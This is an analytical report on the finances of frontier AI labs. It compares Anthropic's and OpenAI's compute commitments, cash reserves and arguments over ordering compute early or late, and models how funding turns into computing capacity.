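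Public announcements are a much poorer guide to these commitments than the prospectus. Before the prospectus appeared, InterCapital added up Anthropic's announced deals and reached about $145 billion, with $100 billion going to Amazon and $45 billion to SpaceX. That was less than a sixth of the total Anthropic later filed. The sum left out a large deal with Google and Broadcom, whose size Anthropic had announced in gigawatts instead of dollars.

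Double counting is easiest when several companies have obligations tied to the same payment. Anthropic reports the rent on its Google chips, the financing company owes the money borrowed to buy them, and Broadcom guarantees most of that debt. If no one defaults, Anthropic's rent repays the debt and Broadcom pays nothing, so only the rent belongs in a list of Anthropic's commitments. Similarly, Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for the Ohio site covers rent and power bills that OpenAI's affiliate already owes.

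Adding up commitments across companies creates a similar problem. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity, and Google has to buy chips, buildings and power to provide it. Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of commitments probably includes some of those purchases, so adding the two companies' totals would count the same data centres twice, once when Google pays for them and again when Anthropic rents them.

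### Anthropic's uncommitted reserve over two years

Anthropic's uncommitted reserve can be estimated for the two years from October 2026 to September 2028. The calculation needs three inputs besides the reserve.

Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers $70.7 billion in the first year. It has not given a figure for the second year, but it expects to pay another $380.9 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that would be $117 billion a year. If payments instead grow at a steady rate from $70.7 billion, the second year's total would be about $88 billion. An estimate of $100 billion, between those two figures, brings the two-year total to about $171 billion.

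Costs other than compute were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter, including $3.1 billion in stock pay and donation-matching charges that used no cash. The remaining $4.6 billion or so was cash costs, or about $18 billion a year at that rate.

Cape Fear Advisors give two revenue paths for the first four quarters. The high path, $193.6 billion, assumes that revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter. The low path, $81.7 billion, is consistent with growth slowing each quarter as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters of 2026, until it almost stops. For the second year, we assume that revenue stays at its last-quarter level on each path. Other costs stay flat on the low path and grow in line with revenue on the high one.

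| October 2026 to September 2028, $ billion | Low revenue | High revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first year | 82 | 194 |
| Revenue, second year | 84 | 314 |
| Other cash costs | 37 | 138 |
| Revenue left for suppliers | 129 | 370 |
| Promised payments | 171 | 171 |
| Needed from the reserve | 42 | 0 |
| Uncommitted part of September's $132 billion | 90 | 132 |
| Uncommitted part of about $250 billion after the listing | 208 | 250 |

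On the high path, revenue covers all costs and the whole reserve is uncommitted, though a lab growing that fast would almost certainly sign more contracts. On the low path, Anthropic needs about $42 billion of its reserve to pay suppliers, but most of the money raised in the listing is still uncommitted.

Revenue could turn out lower than in the low path, where it still ends up 23% higher than in the third quarter. Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. The two years' promises would use up September's $132 billion if revenue averaged about $38 billion a year, 44% below the third-quarter rate. The $250 billion held after the listing would cover both years' promised payments and other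 costs even with no revenue.

Two choices by Anthropic could change the low-path result considerably. Borrowing from Broadcom to pay chip rent would leave more of the reserve free for now. If the promised payments count SpaceX only until the earliest date Anthropic can leave, keeping SpaceX's capacity for the full two years would cost roughly $50 billion more than leaving on that date.

### When a reserve of over $100 billion has nothing free

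The answer also depends on the length of the period. From October 2026 to the end of 2030, revenue on the low path would total about $354 billion if it stayed flat after the first year. Other costs would take $78 billion, leaving $276 billion for suppliers, but suppliers are due $452 billion. The $176 billion shortfall is larger than Anthropic's September reserve.

On that assumption, Anthropic held $132 billion in September, $44 billion less than it needed to pay for what it had already ordered. The listing raised enough to cover that shortfall and leave about $74 billion uncommitted. Some of the contracts may fall through if suppliers can't meet their conditions, which would reduce the amount Anthropic owes.

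OpenAI could be in a similar position within two years. The forecasts described earlier imply that it will burn at least $106 billion between October 2026 and September 2028, about as much as it held at the start of that period.

OpenAI plans to spend that $106 billion but has not published how much of it is under contract. If most of it is under binding contract, almost none of OpenAI's reserve is free, and any new project would need new capital or faster revenue growth. If much of it is still optional, OpenAI could keep tens of billions of dollars by slowing its expansion.

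## Why labs spend early or hold back

A lab that wants more computing capacity in late 2027 has to order most of it in 2026, because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. It doesn't know how much its customers will be paying by then. If it orders too much, its revenue won't cover what it owes suppliers, and if it orders too little, it will have to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers.

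A cash reserve lets a lab survive a compute order that turns out too large, so how much cash to hold and how much compute to order are a single decision. Anthropic and OpenAI argued for different answers in early 2026, but their behaviour has since become more similar.

### Amodei's argument for ordering less

In February 2026 Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's approach to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked why a company that expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years wasn't buying as much compute as it could. Amodei's answer rests on five premises:

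1. AI that capable will probably arrive within one to three years.
2. Large revenue will follow, but nobody knows how quickly. Companies take time to adopt new technology, so trillions of dollars a year might come one, two or even five years later.
3. A lab has to order compute one to two years before using it, and then pay for it for about five years.
4. A lab that orders for revenue that doesn't arrive goes bankrupt.
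5. A lab that orders too little loses some sales and research, but survives.

Amodei concluded that Anthropic should order less compute than its growth trend implied. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. On that trend, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To match that revenue, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

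He also mentioned two larger errors, in which growth is fivefold instead of tenfold or arrives a year late. The table shows the shortfall in each case, counting only compute costs.

| What happens | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue slightly below the trend | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold growth each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
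| Tenfold growth, one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The $800 billion example is the best known but the least convincing. A lab with a little over $200 billion in reserve could cover most of the first year's gap, and 25% growth would then raise revenue to match the compute bill. No independent lab had that much cash in February 2026, but Anthropic does now. The other two cases support Amodei's point better, because no lab could plausibly raise a large enough reserve to cover them.

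The fifth premise depends on how much a lab gains from having more compute than its rivals. Amodei said models improve with the logarithm of training compute, so each extra dollar buys less improvement than the one before. He doubted that $1 trillion a year would be much more useful than $300 billion. Patel replied that the difference would matter if a competitor was spending the trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

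Both could be right. A small improvement in a model can bring in a lot of revenue if customers switch quickly to the best model, and GPT-5 arguably lost its lead within three months.

Although Amodei argued for caution, he said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest companies in the industry. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's $50 billion plan for US infrastructure with the $200 billion that Amazon then intended to invest in 2026 alone. But Amazon can pay for a mistake with profits from its other businesses. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have similar protection from their parent companies, so ordering early is less dangerous for them.

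### Whether a lab can escape its commitments

A lab that orders too much capacity goes bankrupt only if it can't cancel the contracts, transfer the capacity to another company or borrow until revenue catches up. Labs can do each of these to some extent.

Anthropic can't freely cancel most of its largest contracts, but it can commit in stages. Under Anthropic Direct, its programme of leased chips in dedicated facilities, it secures data centre space early and delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the prospectus quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Since chips are the expensive part, this leaves most of the spending uncommitted. The drawback is that Anthropic may have to wait for chips once it knows what it needs.

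Labs can also realistically sell spare capacity while compute is scarce. SpaceX owns a frontier lab and still rents computing capacity to Anthropic. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI CFO：一年前买的算力涨了3—5倍，可惜还是买少了* reports Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying that second-hand hardware was selling for three to five times its earlier price. At such prices, a lab that had ordered too much could resell the excess at a profit if its contract allowed it.

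Labs can resell spare computing capacity much less easily if the whole industry has ordered too much. If a lab loses customers to a rival, the rival needs more chips and may take over that lab's capacity. But if companies everywhere adopt AI more slowly than expected, every lab has spare capacity and nobody wants to rent it. Amodei was mainly worried about slow adoption, so high resale prices during a shortage do little to address his concern.

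Lenders have been willing to finance compute against a lab's future payments. Epoch AI describes $34.5 billion of debt financing for Google chips that Anthropic leases. Investors accepted 5.75% on the largest part, which Broadcom supports, and asked for 8.5% on $4.5 billion that has no such support and ranks behind the rest. So they were willing to take some risk on Anthropic itself, and they agreed to much of this before its revenue jumped in 2026.

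A lab in trouble would have to raise money in worse conditions. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk competes with many of those companies to sell computing capacity, so he is not neutral. But the technology analyst Nick Patience notes that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, yielded around 15% in November. If a lab borrowed at that rate for long, the interest would turn a temporary shortfall into a permanent one.

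Missing a payment would also be less final than Amodei's word "bankrupt" suggests. If Anthropic stopped paying rent on the Google chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the hardware sold, and would then cover much of the lenders' remaining loss. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and own stakes in it, so they have reasons to renegotiate. US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts, and drop some contracts with a court's permission. New owners could keep the models and many of the staff. The shareholders could still lose their whole investment, and the founders could lose control of the lab, which Amodei may regard as ruin.

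Amodei also said Anthropic is protected by its margins, which give it room for error, and by selling mainly to businesses, whose spending he considers steadier than consumers'. The prospectus weakens the claim about businesses. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, many of whom can leave at short notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. If enough of them accept, more of its revenue will be fixed some years ahead, as its compute bill is.

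### OpenAI's argument for ordering early

OpenAI believes it would have grown faster with more compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and gives three years of figures.

| End of year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
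| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar believes that "more compute in these periods would have led to faster customer adoption". OpenAI made the same case when it announced its $122 billion round in March, arguing that more compute produces better models, better models attract more customers, and their payments buy more compute. By this reasoning, a lab that orders late loses sales now and has a weaker model to sell later. Friar adds that labs have to commit to good capacity years in advance, and that "access to compute defines who can scale".

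The steady ratio in the table is weaker evidence than it looks that extra compute brings in customers. OpenAI orders compute because it expects demand, so compute and revenue would grow together even if the extra capacity had attracted no one. The two can also grow at different rates. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute expense rose 77% while its revenue rose 47%.

OpenAI's hurried purchases of expensive computing capacity in 2025 are better evidence for Friar's claim, because a company with chips to spare wouldn't make them.

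Even so, extra sales don't guarantee extra profit. Amodei puts the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which is at or above OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt, so on average its capacity made no profit. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research. Revenue per gigawatt used to serve customers was about $21 billion, more than Amodei's cost estimate. Early orders therefore look profitable if the lab can sell the extra capacity instead of using most of it for research.

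OpenAI also says that it limits its risk. Friar writes that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears, "without locking in more of the future than the market has earned". *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) stresses keeping a choice of suppliers and types of hardware as conditions change. In February, Amodei complained that some rivals, without naming them, seemed not to understand the risks they were taking. Friar describes how OpenAI buys compute in much the same way as Amodei describes how Anthropic does. The two companies differ more over how much revenue to expect.

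### A model of the decision

An invented lab, larger than the one in earlier sections, is deciding how much compute to order for next year. It survives the year if:

**revenue + reserve ≥ compute commitments + other costs**

The largest order it can safely make is therefore:

**lowest plausible revenue + reserve − other costs**

Every extra $1 billion in the reserve permits another $1 billion of commitments.

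A worked example also requires an estimate of how much revenue the lab's compute can support. Amodei gave Patel a simplified picture of the industry in which a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, using half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. At that ratio, each dollar spent on compute supports $1.50 of revenue. In this example, other costs are $20 billion, and customers may want to spend $60 billion, $120 billion or $240 billion. The table shows how much cash the lab gains or loses over the year, in billions of dollars.

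| Compute ordered | Most it can sell | Demand of 60 | Demand of 120 | Demand of 240 | Reserve needed to survive every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 120 | −40 | +20 | +20 | 40 |
| 160 | 240 | −120 | −60 | +60 | 120 |

A lab with $40 billion in reserve can order $80 billion of compute and survive the worst case, though with nothing left. With $120 billion in reserve, it can order $160 billion of compute.

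Ordering too little compute also reduces profit. If demand turns out to be $240 billion, the lab that ordered $80 billion of compute makes $20 billion instead of the $60 billion it could have made, so it forgoes $40 billion because of the shortage. The lab that ordered $40 billion forgoes $60 billion. These losses are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any accounts.

If the lab orders a dollar too much compute, it loses that dollar, while ordering a dollar too little loses it 50 cents, the $1.50 of missed revenue minus the dollar it saved. An extra dollar of compute is therefore worth ordering only if the lab is more than two-thirds sure of selling what that compute supports. If the lab could use all of the extra compute for customers, each dollar would support $3 of revenue, and the lab would need to be only one-third sure. This is one reason labs with high margins can order more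 compute when demand is uncertain.

Two labs can use the same model and reach different decisions because they expect different demand. If all three outcomes are equally likely, the $80 billion order breaks even on average and the $160 billion order loses $40 billion. If a more optimistic lab puts the chance of high demand at 70%, middling demand at 20% and low demand at 10%, the larger order makes $18 billion on average and the smaller one $14 billion. But a lab with only $40 billion in reserve would take on a 30% chance of failing if it placed the larger order, for an average gain of $4 billion over the smaller one.

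The reserve also protects a lab that forecasts demand correctly but expects it too soon. Suppose the lab orders $160 billion a year, and demand is $60 billion in the first year and $240 billion in the second. With $120 billion in reserve, it starts the second year with no cash and then makes $60 billion. If it has only $100 billion, it runs out of cash before demand rises, unless someone lends it the other $20 billion.

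The lab can hold less cash in reserve if it can cancel some of its contracts. Suppose it can cancel half of the $160 billion order on 90 days' notice, and that half costs 25% more. If the lab sees on the first day that demand will be low and gives notice, it loses $65 billion over the year instead of $120 billion, so it needs a much smaller reserve. If demand is high and it keeps the whole order, it makes $40 billion instead of $60 billion, so it has in effect paid a $20 billion insurance premium.

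The model leaves out two things that favour ordering more. Customers who can't get enough capacity may leave for good, and researchers can use spare chips to develop the next AI model. The model also covers only one or two years, although the contracts last longer, and a lab that uses up its reserve in the first bad year won't have it in the third.

### Other reasons to hold cash

Labs hold some of their cash because they can't yet buy what they want to spend it on. Amodei told Patel that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027 even if Anthropic wanted to order it. He estimated that the whole industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026. Financing also arrives slowly, even for chips that suppliers have promised. Epoch AI expects the lenders behind Anthropic's Google chips to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the hardware is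 delivered. Anthropic can't turn cash it raised in November 2026 into much new long-term capacity until well into 2027.

A large reserve might also reassure the people who lend to a lab's suppliers, because a lab with plenty of cash looks more likely to pay what it has promised. Many suppliers borrow against that promise, and Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that if this financing becomes unavailable, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Cutting the interest rate on $35 billion of debt by one percentage point would save $350 million a year.

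There is little evidence for this motive, though. Epoch AI attributes the lenders' confidence mainly to the hardware, the long leases and the support of Broadcom and Google, rather than to the size of Anthropic's reserve. The reserve probably matters more to smaller suppliers, who can't offer lenders a guarantee from a company like Google.

The best-studied reason to hold cash is fear that funding will stop. Companies that do a lot of R&D are especially exposed because they can't easily use research as security for a loan. They also find it costly to stop and restart projects, since researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. In *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing*, Brown and Petersen (2011) estimated that young US companies used their cash to reduce swings in R&D spending by about 75% during the boom and collapse in share sales between 1998 and 2002. Companies with easier access to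 finance kept R&D steady without relying on cash reserves.

*Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (Bates, Kahle and Stulz, 2009) found a similar motive over a longer period. Cash and securities rose from 10.5% of assets at the average US industrial company in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. The main causes included riskier cash flows and more R&D. The paper found no consistent evidence that managers were hoarding money for their own purposes.

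Cash and securities made up roughly 80% of OpenAI's assets at the end of 2025, compared with an average of 23%. OpenAI rents most of its equipment, so it had few other assets. The difference therefore reflects how labs obtain compute more than how cautious they are.

These studies suggest that labs should raise money when investors are keen and keep some for when they aren't. The studies apply imperfectly to AI labs because most of a lab's R&D budget goes to compute, and a lab can stop renting chips more easily than it can rebuild a team of researchers. But if the lab has signed a compute contract it can't cancel, stopping an experiment saves no money, so it still needs a reserve to cover the payments.

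Investors may not want a company to have several years' cash in hand. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined 794 venture-backed companies. Investors paid in stages so they could check progress and stop funding a company if it disappointed them. They checked more often when a company had few physical assets or spent heavily on R&D, both of which are true of an AI lab that rents its hardware.

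Investment paid in stages is a poor substitute for a reserve. Amazon's last $35 billion for OpenAI depends on a stock market listing or on milestones, and OpenAI could find these conditions hardest to meet when it most needs the money. In the survival model, only money that would still arrive in the low-revenue case should count towards the reserve. By listing in November, Anthropic raised cash that investors cannot withhold later.

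### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's revenue soon exceeded Amodei's cautious case, which was fivefold growth from $10 billion a year to $50 billion by the end of 2026. Epoch AI reports that revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May, and in the third quarter it was running at about $68 billion a year.

The company had not bought enough compute for this. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its coding and office products, surprised it, and it "scrambled" to find capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In October it was still struggling to get enough from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). All three also compete with Anthropic, and Forlini notes the prospectus's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

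Customers noticed the shortage. Patience cites a November survey by Futurum, a research firm, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These limits included the allowances in customers' payment plans, which a lab may set for commercial reasons rather than because it lacks chips. Still, the gap between Claude and the others is hard to explain without a chip shortage.

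Anthropic could buy capacity late, but it paid more and accepted less established suppliers. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of more expensive compute on short-term contracts. In *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, Hsiao (2026) interprets a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, a company then seven months old, as part of a hedging strategy. Spreading orders among many suppliers reduces the damage if one fails, but an established lab would be unlikely to choose such a new supplier if the large cloud companies had enough capacity to sell. Patience adds that another supplier, Lambda, missed a lease deadline, which may let Anthropic end a $34.9 billion contract. Ending it would save money in later years, but Anthropic would have to look for replacement chips.

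These purchases contradict part of Amodei's third premise. Anthropic signed its first SpaceX agreement in May and was apparently using billions of dollars' worth of the capacity by the summer. Labs need to order one to two years ahead to get capacity at a good price, but they can get some within months if another company has more than it needs, which they can't always count on. Friar's warning about late buyers is also too strong for 2026, since Anthropic still got capacity.

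Anthropic's spending ratios give a rough estimate of what the shortage cost. The company spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. At the earlier ratio, its third-quarter compute bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. Some of the increase may have paid for extra research, so buying late may not explain all of it. Because other costs grew more slowly than revenue, the adjusted operating margin fell only from 19% to 15%, which left adjusted operating profit about $0.7 billion lower than it would have been at the earlier margin. Neither figure includes sales lost to the shortage.

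The sales Anthropic lost because it had too few chips could be large, but the slowdown in its growth doesn't measure them. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker third quarter partly to customers' dislike of some Claude models, a strong rival model from OpenAI and worries about data retention. Some people also blamed the season. More chips would not have fixed most of these problems.

Ordering enough compute in advance would have been a large gamble. By Amodei's proportions, $68 billion of revenue needs about $45 billion of compute a year. If Anthropic had ordered that much and its revenue had only doubled to $20 billion, it would have lost $25 billion before paying any other costs. Waiting meant spending a few billion dollars on expensive short-term capacity, which was reasonable compared with that risk. This suggests Amodei's caution was sound given what he knew, though a somewhat larger early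 order would clearly have been worthwhile.

By November Anthropic had become much bolder. In the 12 months after September it was due to pay suppliers about $70 billion, or about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The lab that was ruined in Amodei's February example owed $1.25. Anthropic was safer because of its larger reserve, which after the listing could cover the whole year's payments even if customers paid nothing.

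OpenAI ordered compute earlier and has kept ordering more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its planned compute spending by more than 40% between February and July, to $856 billion. Other accounts put the plan at $750 billion. In November, OpenAI signed another six-year contract, for 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. At Amodei's rough cost per gigawatt, the contract would add $27 billion to $41 billion in spending over the six years.

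OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 rose far above its forecast, but this does not show that it ordered too much compute. Its third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, and its customers reported fewer problems with limits than Anthropic's did. According to Stan, the forecast for total cash burn fell to $278 billion even as the compute plan grew, so OpenAI expected revenue to pay for the additional compute. If that revenue comes late, OpenAI has less cash than Anthropic to cover the delay, and raising more has become harder. Customers used the capacity in 2026, but OpenAI has not yet shown that they will pay enough to cover its cost.

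### Telling restraint from inability to spend

Outsiders can't tell from a large reserve alone whether a lab has chosen not to spend or can't find capacity to buy. The prices it pays help distinguish the two. A lab that pays extra for immediate capacity wants more than its suppliers will provide at normal prices. A lab that is deliberately holding back would turn down capacity offered on ordinary terms and wouldn't need to limit its customers' use. Such refusals rarely become public, so restraint is harder to prove than a shortage.

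A lab that is short of money, by contrast, has a small reserve relative to its expected burn, draws on its credit lines, and accepts high interest rates or a lower valuation. Anthropic had $132 billion in September and billions of dollars of unused credit while paying a premium for short-term compute, so it was short of chips, not cash.

Executives' explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company that can't buy more compute has a reason to call itself prudent. Amodei's are more credible than most because he gave them in February, before the shortage became severe, and accepted then that Anthropic might be unable to meet demand. He also told Patel that labs make profits when they underestimate demand, because more of their compute then serves customers and less is left for research. By that reasoning, Anthropic's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a sign that it had ordered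 too little compute.

The same lab can hold back by choice at one time and be limited by circumstances at another. Anthropic's small orders before 2026 were at least partly a choice. It did not choose its shortage in the autumn, but it is now choosing to put off ordering chips for future data centres.

The next evidence should come in early 2027, when Anthropic can first give notice on its SpaceX capacity. Cape Fear Advisors expects this to be the first supply Anthropic gives up, since it is expensive and Anthropic has said it will replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If Anthropic keeps paying after it is free to leave, it is probably still short of chips. If it gives notice while customers are still hitting limits, it has started to put margins ahead of growth.

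## How funding turns into computing power and AI progress

A lab that raised money in November 2026 could release a better model by the end of 2027 if it spent the money on renting chips that were already running. If it paid for a new data centre instead, the model would probably not appear until late 2029, mostly because of the time needed for construction.

### From capital to a released model

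The table shows the delay at each step. The times for buying chips and for construction come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025).

| Step | Typical delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract | Weeks to months | Negotiation |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Negotiation and delivery |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Construction and power |
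| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years | Construction and power |
| Expanding chip production | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one | Chipmaking equipment and permits |
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to 3 months | Cabling and testing |
| Experiments and the final training run | Several months to over a year | Compute, data and researchers' time |
| Preparing the release | About 3 months | Testing and product work |

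The installation times come from CoreWeave, which cut its own from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. The last row uses the delay that Denain and Wu assumed when they matched labs' spending to released models.

Suppose a lab takes two months to sign a contract for a new site, 18 months to build it, three months to install the chips, nine months to experiment and train, and three months to prepare the release. If the money arrives in November 2026, the lab releases the resulting model in October 2029. A lab that rents working chips skips construction and installation and could release its model in about 14 months.

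Labs often sign contracts before they have the money to pay for them, and lenders may pay for a building years before the lab pays rent. Much of the cash Anthropic raised in November will go towards capacity it had already ordered. New capital speeds up AI development only if it lets a lab buy compute it would otherwise have bought later or not at all.

Once the chips are running, a lab can do more computation in its final training run by using more of them or by running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Chips and methods improve during a long run, so a lab can do better by starting later. Labs will probably reach that limit around 2027. They will then need more chips, and so more capital, to replace the growth from longer runs,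 which have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

### Where money is the limit

Money has not been the main limit for the best-funded labs in 2026. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute while holding more than $100 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) estimated in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion this year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Part of that money pays for leases and power for future sites, so it adds no capacity in 2026.

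The bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The factories that make the processors had spare capacity. Chipmakers and their suppliers have to make the investments that can relieve these shortages, so a lab's cash helps only if it leads them to expand.

Money matters more for smaller cloud companies. Executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda appear in a sponsored article in The Information whose headline calls capital "the real AI bottleneck". All three companies need to borrow heavily, which gives them a reason to stress the point. Even so, CoreWeave's executive said that lenders will always fund capacity if the customer has a strong credit rating, and Lambda's said the difficulty is timing, since customers want chips sooner than anyone can build a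 data centre. If an AI lab lacks a strong rating, its supplier may have trouble borrowing, and the lab then waits longer for its compute however much cash it holds.

### Growth in spending and growth in compute

A lab can buy more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar:

**growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar**

If a lab triples its spending each year and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, its compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If its spending grows only 1.5-fold, its compute grows 2.1-fold. The years needed for a tenfold increase equal log 10 divided by the log of the yearly growth factor.

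| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Years to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3.1 |
| No growth | 1.4 times | 6.8 |

The figure of 1.4 is close to the long-run trend, but compute per dollar doesn't rise smoothly. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A lab renewing its lease on the same chips at the higher price would get 23% less compute per dollar, and tripling its spending would multiply its compute by only 2.3.

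The formula also works differently for labs that own their chips. If a lab owns a million chips and spends the same amount as last year to buy another million, its compute doubles. A lab that rents a million chips and spends the same amount the next year still has a million, unless prices fall or it switches to better chips. So a freeze in spending would slow compute growth sooner at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, than at Google, which owns them.

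Different kinds of computation also become cheaper at different rates. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Raw capacity counts only arithmetic operations, but agents also benefit from newer hardware's larger memory and faster connections between chips.

Spending growth may slow as projects get bigger. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but will fund a smaller one and look at the returns before deciding on the next. It also argued that bigger projects take longer to produce those returns. Compute investment grows by a factor of 3.2 a year if each tenfold step takes two years, and by 2.2 if it takes three.

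Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. On the trend at the time, a lab would have had $1 trillion of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. The forecast started from spending growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI, but the company planned to triple its spending in 2026. Builders have kept up too. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Labs have also signed contracts years ahead without waiting to see what the previous expansion earned, contrary to the argument's assumption that investors wouldn't allow this.

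### Whether financing will limit compute

In August 2026, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a test case for whether a shortage of finance would stop labs from expanding. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion plan for US infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan by August 2026. Lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

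About $35 billion of this is the debt for Google chips described earlier. The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site, a separate company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss. The lenders put up the money before construction, and future rent repays the loans.

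The largest lenders still charge for risk. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings and Google supports the lease, yet the $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI attributes the rate to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence supports this for labs backed by a larger company. Broadcom backs 87% of the chip debt. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by the end of 2028, but it is less clear that the arrangement can grow that much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, which would put the total at up to $1 trillion, about 20 times the debt in Epoch AI's test.

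The guarantors' finances are also getting tighter. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's capital spending has since exceeded its own operating cash flow. If demand for AI fell, the guarantors could face claims from several labs' lenders while their own AI revenue was falling. Epoch AI made its projection before the autumn, when borrowing became more expensive for some AI infrastructure companies.

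### How long labs can outgrow the world's supply

Labs have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The five best-resourced labs probably had less than half. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, open models and older uses such as choosing which ads to show.

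The remaining share limits how long this can last:

**years left = log(maximum share ÷ current share) ÷ log(lab growth ÷ world growth)**

Epoch AI gives an example in which two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third a year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% in just under five. The world total may grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the amount of computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, the two labs would reach 80% in about three years.

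After that, a lab's compute could grow only as fast as the world's. If compute per dollar grew 1.4 times a year, AI investment would have to grow about 2.9 times a year for the world's compute to quadruple annually. Investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2029, or almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI sharply accelerated the whole economy. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, similarly argues that investors can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

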